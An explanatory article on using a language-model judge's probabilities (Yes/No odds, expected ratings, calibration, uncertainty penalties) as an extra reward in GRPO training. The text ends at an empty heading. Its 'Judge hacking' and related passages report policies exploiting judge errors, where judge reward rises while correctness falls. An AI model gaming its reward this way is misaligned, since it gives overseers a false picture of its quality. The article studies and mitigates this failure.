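# A judge's output distribution as an additional reward in reinforcement learning of language models

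## What is a judge's output distribution, and how can it serve as a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more likely. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a rule, such as comparing the final answer with an answer key. It can also come from a second model, the judge, which receives the response and a question about its quality. If the judge is a language model, it computes a probability for every word it could answer with before it outputs one. The probabilities of the possible verdicts form its output distribution, or judge distribution. Researchers have used this distribution as the whole reward and, more recently, as a supplement to another reward. Most of the direct evidence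 on its use as a supplement comes from 2026 preprints on models of up to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### A pencil problem

Suppose the policy, the language model in training, is asked how many pencils remain after a school buys 7 boxes of 12 and hands out 30. It writes "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 30 = 54." An answer checker extracts the 54 and returns 1 because it matches the stored answer; it would return 0 for any other number. This is a verifiable reward because a rule computes it. A judge instead receives the problem and the response, followed by "Is this correct?", and assigns a probability of 0.72 to Yes and 0.28 to No. The judge probability is the probability of the favourable verdict, here 0.72. A hard verdict keeps only the likelier word, here Yes, so it would not distinguish this response from one with a judge probability of 0.99.

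These probabilities come from the same computation that lets a language model write. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, the logit $z_i$, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\gamma)}$$

The temperature $\gamma$ controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. The model writes a response by drawing a token from this distribution, appending it to the text and repeating the process. A verdict needs only one such step. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, end their prompt with "Is the response correct? Answer Yes or No only" and compute the reward from the logits of those two words at the next position. Because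 the judge generates no text, scoring takes little enough computation to be practical in training runs with many responses.

The verdicts can be other words, such as True and False or the scores 1 to 10, and the question can be about subjects other than mathematics. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a commercial judge, Jev, that returns the probability that a response meaningfully helps to cause harm. On harmful prompts, the basic reward is one minus that probability. A trainer without access to the probabilities can estimate them by sampling the judge repeatedly. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) samples a judge's verdict on which of two debaters is right eight times and averages the votes, so six votes out of eight count as 0.75.

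A judge is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 72 per cent of the responses it gives a probability of 0.72 are correct. Judges differ in how well calibrated they are, so the probability alone does not establish how often such responses are correct. On human-labelled safety data, Lee and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency) of 0.014 for Jev, against 0.049 and 0.056 for two open safety classifiers.

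### From rewards to updates

In reinforcement learning of language models, the state is the prompt plus all tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy, which assigns probabilities to actions, is the language model. The reward is normally given once, at the end of the response.

An answer checker offers no slope to follow: it returns 1 or 0 and gives no hint of how the parameters should change. Policy-gradient methods get around this by working with the policy's own probabilities. They sample responses $y_i$ to a prompt $x$, compute the direction in which the parameters $\theta$ would have to move to make each response more likely, and step along it in proportion to a signed weight, the advantage $A_i$:

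$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

A positive advantage reinforces the response, a negative one suppresses it, and an advantage of zero leaves it alone.

Methods differ in how they get from rewards to advantages. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, compares each response with its siblings. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them, and sets

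$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ has the same $A_i$. The group mean replaces the value model used in an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains this separate network, which is about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO's full objective also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from a reference model, but neither changes the formula above.

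Four responses to the pencil problem show the arithmetic:

| Response | Checker's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84; 84 − 30 = 54 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 7 × 12 = 84; 84 − 30 = 64 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 7 × 12 = 74; 74 − 30 = 44 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 7 + 12 = 19, so none remain | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so the correct response gets 0.75/0.433 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the general case. With $k$ correct responses among $G$, the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, each correct response gets $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$, and each wrong one gets $-k/(G\sigma)$. A response therefore gets a larger value if it is the only correct one than if it is one of three. The paper also proves that the size of a prompt's total update scales with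 $\sigma$, so an evenly split group changes the policy most, and a group whose responses are all correct or all wrong does not change it.

### Why add a judge term

The most mechanical reason to want a second signal is that the policy learns nothing from that unanimous group. If all four responses are wrong, or all four are right, every reward equals the mean and the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations then set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. How often this happens depends on how hard the problems are for the policy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) calculates the frequency for a model of about one billion parameters on GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems. Under one prompt, the model got 0.08 per cent of its answers right, and a group of eight was entirely wrong with probability 0.994. A better prompt raised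 the success rate to 18.3 per cent, and 80 per cent of groups then gave a training signal. Unanimous groups become common again late in training, once the policy solves nearly every problem.

Judge probabilities rarely tie. Suppose four wrong responses receive 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The checker's advantages are all zero, while the judge's are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The group then pushes the policy towards the wrong response with the highest judge probability, which may be one with a single slip in otherwise sound working, or one that is merely fluent. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how weak the evidence is, since probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 would give exactly the same advantages. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several remedies besides a judge, including DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces unanimous groups by sampling again.

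Another reason is that the checker's output depends only on the final answer. A response that reads "7 × 12 = 94, and 94 − 30 = 54" earns the full reward, so training makes its two errors more likely along with the rest of the text. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grad2Reward* that this would be a serious defect in medical advice, where every part of a response has to be sound. A judge also receives the working, but whether its verdict reflects the working depends on the prompt. Shen and colleagues ask the judge whether the response is correct, but Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asks only whether the final answer is correct. The judge's probability is then an estimate of what a checker would have returned.

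Finally, a checker needs a reference answer. Well-structured reference answers exist mainly for mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) identifies this dependence as a limit on the scale and variety of training data. Even in school mathematics, Shen and colleagues had only 7,356 labelled GSM8K training problems, compared with a machine-generated extension of about 385,000 questions, some of which came with wrong answers. A judge that works without a reference can score responses to all of them. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a 2024 survey by Li, Dong and colleagues, distinguishes this reference-free judging from reference-based judging, in which the prompt also contains a reference answer. It warns that reference-free verdicts are poor in domains where the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. Reference-based judging still needs labels, but it can check answers that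 a string comparison would mishandle.

### Three quantities that look similar

Several other numbers in this literature lie between 0 and 1 and are meant to measure response quality, but evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

A trained reward model is a network trained to output a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, it learns from human comparisons between responses, so only differences between scores carry meaning. For reasoning tasks, the training data are often correct and incorrect solutions. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a classifier trained on such solutions with a model that answers "Is the answer correct?", where the score is the probability of Yes. In one example, a solution overlooks the word "each" in a problem about the price of streaming services. The classifier gave this wrong solution a score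 of 0.999. The generative model, which wrote out many checks of the steps and averaged the probability of Yes over them, gave it 0.0015. This is a single hand-picked example, and the generative model had been trained for the task; off-the-shelf models with only a prompt typically did worse than trained verifiers in the same experiments. But a prompted judge can be applied to a wider range of tasks. Shen and colleagues tested reward signals on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. A reranker trained on GSM8K solutions scored the correct response higher in 87.5 per cent of pairs on GSM8K and 80.5 per cent on SVAMP, another set of school maths problems. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, did so in 88.0 and 93.0 per cent of pairs with the Yes/No prompt and no training for the task.

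The policy's confidence in its own answer is also a probability, but it comes from the model being trained. The policy might put 0.95 on "54" as its next token while a judge puts 0.72 on Yes. The policy's confidence changes with every update and can rise without the policy becoming more accurate. Some methods do train on it. RL-ZVP, which *EP-GRPO* lists among the remedies for unanimous groups, derives advantages from the policy's entropy, the spread of its next-token distribution. *Grad2Reward* is a borderline case because its judge is a frozen copy of the initial policy. The copy still counts as a judge because it answers a question about a finished response and stays fixed while the policy is trained.

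A teacher's likelihood of the response is the quantity most easily confused with a judge's probability, because both come from a second model. To compute it, one runs the response through a stronger model and records the probability that model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. On-policy distillation uses these values as a reward. They measure how closely the response resembles what the teacher would have written, so a correct solution in an unusual style can score badly. In the pair test of Shen and colleagues, the average token likelihood under Gemma3-12B picked the correct GSM8K response 49.5 per cent of the time, about chance, while the same model's Yes/No probability picked it 85.0 per cent of the time. With Qwen3-8B on competition problems, however, the likelihood did slightly better than the Yes/No probability, at 93.6 against 91.0 per cent.

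### Judge hacking

A judge makes mistakes, and training a policy against it favors responses that exploit them. Wang gives a clear example, a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task is to find the total. The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly found 5, 8 and 28 but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model with 7 billion parameters and no access to the reference answer, gave this response a rescaled probability of 0.82 and accepted it.

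A single wrong response that the judge accepts is a false positive, and every judge produces some before any training. In judge hacking, the judge's reward rises over training without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure. Detecting this requires a gold label, a more trusted measure of quality that plays no part in the reward. Wang used the reference answers as the gold label. In one set of runs, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge for 150 steps. The share of its answers to held-out problems that the judge accepted rose from 0.57 to 0.91, while the share that was correct fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

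### The judge alone and the judge as an addition

In Wang's runs the judge supplied the entire reward, and much of the available evidence, especially on judge hacking, concerns this judge-only setup. An additional reward, computed from the judge's output distribution, instead supplements a primary reward that still represents the main objective. The two rewards may apply to the same response, for instance as a weighted sum, or to different prompts. Shen and colleagues, for example, use the checker to score labelled problems and the judge to score unlabelled ones.

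GRPO compares each response with the others in its group, so the checker's reward protects against the judge's errors only when the group contains both correct and wrong answers. Suppose the total reward is the checker's reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus half the judge's probability. A fluent wrong answer that the judge rates 0.82 then earns 0.41, while a clumsy correct one rated 0.30 earns 1.15. If every response in the group is wrong, the checker gives them all zero and the judge alone determines the ranking, as in judge-only training. The same is true for any prompt without a reference answer. Findings from judge-only runs therefore apply quite directly to these parts of a mixed run, but they don't show how far updates from the other groups and prompts correct the damage.

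Shen and colleagues' runs on SVAMP suggest that the correction can be substantial. When they trained a 350-million-parameter policy on judge probabilities alone, its accuracy plummeted while its reward stayed high, which they call collapse. The policy trained stably once they added labelled problems with a checker. A 125-million-parameter policy trained on judge probabilities alone did not collapse.

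## How is the distribution turned into one number?

In the pencil example, the probabilities of Yes and No added up to 1. In practice, the judge also gives some probability to other first tokens, such as "The" or a line break. Suppose it puts 0.60 on Yes, 0.30 on No and 0.10 on everything else. Depending on the formula, the reward for this response can be as low as 0.34 or as high as 0.80.

### Yes and No

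The simplest choice is the raw probability of Yes, here 0.60. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, use it to rate free-text responses. Its drawback is that it also depends on how much probability goes to irrelevant tokens. A response with 0.40 on Yes and 0.20 on No would earn only 0.40, although Yes is twice as likely as No in both cases. Dividing by the sum of the two removes this effect:

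$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})} = \sigma(G), \qquad G = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}, \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Both responses now get 0.67. The second form is the logistic function of the difference between two logits, and it follows from the softmax formula because the shared denominator cancels. $G$ is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Here it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and it would be zero if the judge were undecided.

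Shen and colleagues divide the log-odds by a temperature $\tau$ and replace small results with zero:

$$r = \begin{cases}\sigma(G/\tau) & \text{if } \sigma(G/\tau) \ge a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1 and raises the reward from 0.67 to 0.80. A temperature of 2 instead lowers the reward from 0.67 to 0.59. The threshold $a$ removes reward differences among responses with low judge probabilities, where the ranking may be mostly noise, but it also brings back ties. The four wrong responses from the earlier example, with judge probabilities from 0.40 down to 0.10, would all earn zero under a threshold of 0.5, and the group would leave the policy unchanged. The 350-million-parameter policy collapsed on SVAMP under this reward.

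A trainer who has some gold labels can estimate the adjustment from them. Platt scaling sets

$$r = \sigma(aG + b)$$

and chooses $a$ and $b$ by maximum likelihood, which means picking the values that make the observed labels most probable. (This $a$ is a slope and has nothing to do with the threshold.) The slope corrects overconfidence or underconfidence, and dividing by a temperature is the special case $a = 1/\tau$, $b = 0$. The intercept corrects a general lean towards Yes or No. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = -1$, the log-odds of 0.69 become −0.65 and the reward falls to 0.34. Such a fit would mean that only about a third of comparable responses in the labelled sample were correct, although the judge put twice as much probability on Yes as on No.

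Wang fits the two parameters separately for each judge, on responses that the policies wrote before reinforcement learning began. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) test a judge that their own company built. They fit the parameters on 1,024 labelled responses from other models and then freeze them. Before fitting, they ask the judge each question with the options in both orders and average the results, because judges tend to favour options in certain positions. If "correct" gets a probability of 0.60 when it comes first and 0.80 when it comes second, the average is 0.70.

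*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes an advantage of working with log-odds, which is that an already calibrated score passes through unchanged, with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. Raw scores are often far from calibrated. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical question answering, reports three fits to the probability of the word True. The slopes were 0.53, 0.57 and 0.54, so the raw log-odds were much too extreme. The intercepts were 0.48, −1.74 and 0.43, which suggests that a fit from one setting may be badly wrong in another. The adjustments reduced calibration error by 39 to 74 per cent.

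Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which makes it more flexible than a single logistic curve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends it for irregular errors that a logistic curve cannot correct, though it needs more labels. Its flat steps are a drawback in GRPO because two responses on the same step receive the same reward.

### Ratings

If the judge answers with a rating from 1 to $K$, the trainer can take the likeliest rating, which is a hard verdict, or the expected rating:

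$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} k\,P(k)$$

The expected rating is the average of the ratings weighted by their probabilities, which are first renormalised over the rating tokens. Suppose one response gets probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the ratings 3, 4 and 5, and another gets 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The most likely rating is 4 for both, so they would tie if that were the reward. Their expected ratings are 0.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.3 and 0.9 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 3.8, so in a group of these two, GRPO would reinforce the first and suppress the second. The renormalised probability of Yes is the same calculation with No counted as 0 and Yes as 1.

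The mean still discards information. A judge that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has an expected rating of 3, the same as a judge that puts all its probability on 3. The mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although nothing in the prompt guarantees this.

### From preference labels to direct rewards

Judge probabilities were first used in reinforcement learning of language models indirectly. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They showed a feedback model a conversation, two candidate responses marked A and B, and a principle, for example to choose the less harmful response. They normalised the model's probabilities for the two letters to get soft labels, such as 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. They then trained a separate preference model on these labels,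 and that model supplied the reward. Soft labels worked much better than hard labels of 0 and 1, and they suggest this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated. They attribute a further gain in robustness to drawing the principle for each comparison from a set of 16.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, began with the same two-stage design for reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Their judge compared each pair of responses in both orders, and they used the averaged probabilities as soft labels to train a reward model. But a reward model trained on the initial policy's responses becomes less reliable as the policy changes. They therefore also tried a variant without a reward model, in which the judge rates each response from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the expected rating under the judge's output distribution, rescaled to lie between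 −1 and 1. With a linear rescaling, an expected rating of 7 becomes 0.33.

On summarisation, human evaluators preferred the direct variant's summaries to those of the policy before reinforcement learning 74 per cent of the time. The figure was 68 per cent for a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the labels of a judge of the same size. The direct variant won 60 per cent of comparisons between the two trained policies. These results favour using the judge directly over training a reward model on its labels. They provide little evidence about the value of the distribution itself, because both policies learned from soft judgements.

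### The mean against the likeliest rating

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares the mean of a judge's distribution with its most likely verdict, without training a policy. Four judges evaluated 2,985 pairs of responses from the RewardBench dataset and 1,132 from MT-Bench, with human annotations identifying the better response in each pair. The judges rated each response alone, rated both in one prompt, or named the better one. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. Across judges, prompts and subsets of the data, the mean did better than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases.

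The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, in per cent, when the judge rated each response alone on a scale of 1 to 9. In the columns marked "reasoning", the judge wrote a brief explanation before giving its rating.

| Judge | Likeliest, reasoning | Likeliest, no reasoning | Mean, reasoning | Mean, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
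| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Most of the difference comes from ties. Without reasoning, Llama's most likely rating was the same for both responses in 35 per cent of the RewardBench pairs, and on those pairs the mean rating chose the better response 69 per cent of the time. Where the most likely ratings differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. A finer scale did not help much. With 99 possible ratings, the accuracy of GPT-4o's most likely rating fell to 81.7 per cent, and Llama's barely changed.

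Wang and colleagues also tested a risk-averse mean, which subtracts a measure of how far the distribution extends below its average. It raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama in the same setting. When a judge had to name the better of two responses, it mattered more whether averaging came before or after choosing a verdict. In one test with Llama, averaging the probabilities from both presentation orders and then taking the most likely verdict gave 73.1 per cent accuracy, while taking a verdict from each order and averaging those gave 56.7. When position bias makes the two verdicts contradict each other, the stronger preference evidently still helps identify the better response.

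Girrbach and colleagues examined sampling, the other common source of hard verdicts, by having twelve judges rate the same responses ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time, and some gave it only 40 to 50 per cent. The ratings also clustered near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, a Llama judge with 70 billion parameters gave equal ratings to both responses in more than 42 per cent of pairs. Expected ratings and the probability of Yes generally matched or beat sampled ratings at picking the preferred response, by up to 5 percentage points on average.

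The probability of Yes was mostly close to 0 or 1, so it correlated less well with graded human ratings than the expected rating did. Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, did not follow the modified prompts, and both methods failed with it. For such judges, Girrbach and colleagues trained a small linear classifier on the judge's internal activations at the position of the verdict, which recovered a usable score. This approach requires labels and access to the judge's weights.

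### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. It needs a different target for questions of taste, where no response is simply correct, and *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of people who would prefer one response to the other. In either case, calibration alone does not make a reward useful. If 30 per cent of all responses are correct, a judge that assigns 0.30 to every response is perfectly calibrated, but it gives all the responses in a group the same score. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore rely mainly on measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the gold label of 0 or 1, which also improves when a judge separates good responses from bad ones.

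The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures ranking ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Platt scaling with a positive slope does not change the AUC, as *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (2026) notes, because it preserves the order of the scores. Similarly, when Li and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma judge, its expected calibration error fell from 0.129 to 0.083, while its agreement with the majority preference stayed at 80.7 per cent.

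GRPO depends more on how the judge ranks the responses in a group than on whether its scores are calibrated. If the judge's score is the only reward and every $r_i$ in a group becomes $cr_i + d$ with $c > 0$, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation are both multiplied by $c$, so the advantages stay the same. A judge that scores every response to one problem 0.2 too high therefore causes no error in the update, even if its scores for the next problem are accurate.

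A temperature also changes the spacing of the scores, though usually only moderately. For example, judge probabilities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.10 give advantages of +1.18, +0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. At a temperature of 0.5, the advantages are +1.07, +0.69, −0.23 and −1.53. No increasing function can correct the order of two responses if the judge gives the wrong one 0.70 and the correct one 0.60.

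An AUC computed over a whole dataset can hide this failure. A judge that recognises only how hard a problem is might give 0.9 to every response on easy problems and 0.2 to every response on hard ones. Its overall AUC would look respectable because most correct responses are to easy problems, but it could not distinguish between responses to the same problem. For GRPO, a more relevant test compares the judge's scores for correct and wrong responses to the same prompt.

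The scale of the scores matters when the trainer skips the division by the standard deviation. Agnihotri and Kapoor do this, with $A_i = r_i - \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. In a group of wrong responses scored 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, the first has an advantage of +0.15. If the scores are ten times smaller, its advantage is only +0.015, so a group whose probabilities are all low produces a small update. The scale also matters when the trainer adds the judge's score to a checker's reward, because spreading the judge's scores further apart increases their influence relative to the checker's reward.

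A judge that is calibrated before training may not stay calibrated, since the policy's responses change. Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration on 25,600 responses that their policy wrote during training. Their judge, which has a readout trained for decisions, had an expected calibration error of 0.074. The error was 0.141 when they used the same underlying language model's ordinary token probabilities, adjusted by the same procedure. On problems that the policy mostly failed, even the better judge's probabilities were too high, averaging 0.28 when 17 per cent of the responses were correct. They compare eight earlier methods that read rewards from judge probabilities, and list none with calibration measured on the policy's own responses during training.

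### Judges that reason first, and hidden probabilities

A judge that writes out its reasoning before the verdict usually states its conclusion there, so the distribution at the verdict token mostly reflects a decision already made. In *Constitutional AI*, reasoning pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on the resulting labels learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the probabilities to 0.20–0.80 helped slightly, and limiting them to 0.40–0.60 helped more. The narrower limits turn both 0.70 and 0.99 into 0.60, so they reduce overconfidence but do not restore the lost distinctions between probabilities.

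Wang and colleagues found that reasoning narrows the distribution. With ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1, the average standard deviation on RewardBench fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it for GPT-4o, and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. This narrowing mainly reduced the accuracy of the mean. In the table above, removing the reasoning raised the mean's accuracy by 6.5 points on average over the four judges, but raised the accuracy of the most likely rating by only 1.4 points.

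Reasoning can also improve a judge's accuracy. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy at choosing the better of two MT-Bench responses fell from 75.4 to 33.4 per cent. The study also used only one reasoning prompt in each setting, and its judges are from 2024, so more recent models may make better use of reasoning. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compares the two approaches by their ranking error on ratings of philosophical and strategic arguments. For Qwen 3.6-27B, the error was 0.108 for the expected rating from a single step and 0.100 for the average of three ratings with reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning reduced the error from 0.065 to 0.050.

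A trainer who wants both the reasoning and a graded score can sample several chains of reasoning $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and average the resulting probabilities:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, c_j)$$

If the interface returns only text, the judge gives a vote of 0 or 1 instead of a probability, and the votes can be averaged, as in the debate experiments, which used eight. An average of eight votes has only nine possible values. If the true probability is 0.72, the standard error of the average is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28/8} \approx 0.16$, which can reverse the order of two similar responses. Scoring a group of eight responses this way also takes 64 judge generations instead of eight single-token evaluations.

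Averaging reduces the noise from sampling but leaves the judge's systematic errors in place. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the Gemma judge's votes agreed with the majority preference in 78.5 per cent of cases with 10 chains of reasoning and 79.2 per cent with 30. Its token probabilities from a single evaluation without reasoning agreed in 80.7 per cent. In the RLAIF experiments, Lee and colleagues found that one chain of reasoning generally improved agreement with human preferences, but averaging over several sampled chains lowered it.

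Repeated sampling also works when the judge does not reason first. Claude Opus 4.8 does not provide token probabilities, so *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* approximates its immediate rating by turning off extended thinking, asking for a number from 0 to 99 and averaging eight replies. OpenAI's interface provided probabilities for only the five most likely tokens when Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*. They considered the loss negligible because the omitted probabilities were often below one in a million. But when a judge is confident in its answer to a Yes/No question, the other answer may not be among the five tokens. The trainer then has to treat that answer's probability as zero, which makes the judge look certain and can create ties among the best responses.

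## Can the spread of the distribution, or its dependence on single words, be rewarded?

The expected rating does not depend on how widely the judge's probabilities spread around it. Suppose the judge gives response A a rating of 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and gives response B a 5 with probability 0.75 and a 1 with probability 0.25. Both have an expected rating of 4. A trainer who would rather reinforce A can subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the standard deviation $\sigma$ or of the entropy $H$ from the mean $\mu$:

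$$r = \mu - \lambda\sigma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k (k-\mu)^2 P(k)}$$

$$r = \mu - \lambda H, \qquad H = -\textstyle\sum_k P(k)\ln P(k)$$

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Standard deviation | 0.45 | 1.73 |
| Entropy | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Mean − 0.5 × standard deviation | 3.78 | 3.13 |
| Mean − 0.5 × entropy | 3.68 | 3.72 |

The entropy and standard deviation penalties rank the responses in opposite orders. Entropy doesn't depend on the distance between ratings, so a split between 1 and 5 gets the same penalty as the same split between 4 and 5. The standard deviation suits a rating scale better because it accounts for that distance.

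With Yes/No verdicts, the spread adds no information beyond the judge probability $p$, because the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Penalizing the spread therefore only makes the reward a different function of $p$, and it can change how responses rank. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a response with $p = 0.10$ gets a reward of −0.05, which is lower than the 0 for a response that the judge rejects with certainty.

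### The argument for a penalty

Lowering the reward where a reward model is uncertain should make its errors less profitable to exploit.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty from this idea. They treat the reward for a response as a random variable with distribution $p$ and let an imaginary adversary replace $p$ with a worse distribution. The adversary pays a cost proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the replacement departs from $p$. The worst case is

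$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

A large $\beta$ heavily penalizes departures from $p$ and keeps the result close to the mean, while a $\beta$ near zero brings it close to the lowest reward with nonzero probability under $p$. If $p$ is Gaussian, the formula reduces to $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This simpler formula can be badly wrong for other distributions. With $\beta = 0.25$, the exact formula gives response B a reward of 1.35, but the Gaussian version gives −2, which is below the lowest rating on the scale.

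Without the adversary, a Bayesian derivation using the same mathematics gives $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which raises the reward for uncertain responses instead of lowering it. The penalty therefore rests on the assumption that the policy will exploit errors, which is plausible in long training runs.

The paper by Hahami and colleagues contains no training runs. Its $p$ would usually come from several reward models or from a model built to estimate its own uncertainty. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent. The paper also requires the variance to reflect the model's epistemic uncertainty, which a prompted judge's probabilities over ratings may not do.

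### Uncertainty in training runs

Recent training methods mostly use reward models built to output an uncertainty estimate. The model in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every response. During training, the method stores recent outputs, computes each new response's uncertainty relative to them, and lowers the mean by that amount. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also counts noise in the human annotations as uncertainty and scales the reward down for both kinds.

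GRPO ignores any shift in reward shared by all responses to a prompt, so subtracting an uncertainty penalty has no effect when the judge is equally unsure about all of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reweights the advantages so that unreliable rewards influence the update less. It estimates uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set intervals that should contain the true value at a chosen rate. In experiments on three preference datasets, the method reportedly improved calibration and reduced reward hacking compared with standard GRPO. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) instead sends uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge.

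*Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closest to penalising a judge's own spread. It trains 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions. Several judges rate each response against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a judge counts for less if its rating distribution has a high variance. In the standard form of such weighting, a rating of 4 with variance 0.2 and a rating of 2 with variance 1 combine to 3.67 instead of the plain average of 3. This shifts the reward towards the more certain judge but does not lower it when both judges are equally unsure. A separate rule, with a threshold of 0.30, drops cases in which the judges disagree. The weighting uses only GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 because Gemini's interface provides no token probabilities.

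None of these designs simply subtracts the spread of one prompted judge's distribution from its mean, so the evidence for that reward is indirect. The offline evidence is also modest. The risk-averse mean that Wang and colleagues tested raised accuracy by about half a point. A much more pessimistic rule, which scores a response by the first percentile of its distribution, did worse than the ordinary mean on RewardBench (84.3 against 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o, and 76.0 against 79.3 per cent for Llama). Some of that loss probably comes from ties, since the first percentile is always a whole number.

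The penalty may also have little effect if the judge reasons before giving its verdict, because the distribution may then have almost no spread. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before naming the better of two RewardBench responses, the standard deviation of its verdict averaged only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Confident errors and unusual answers

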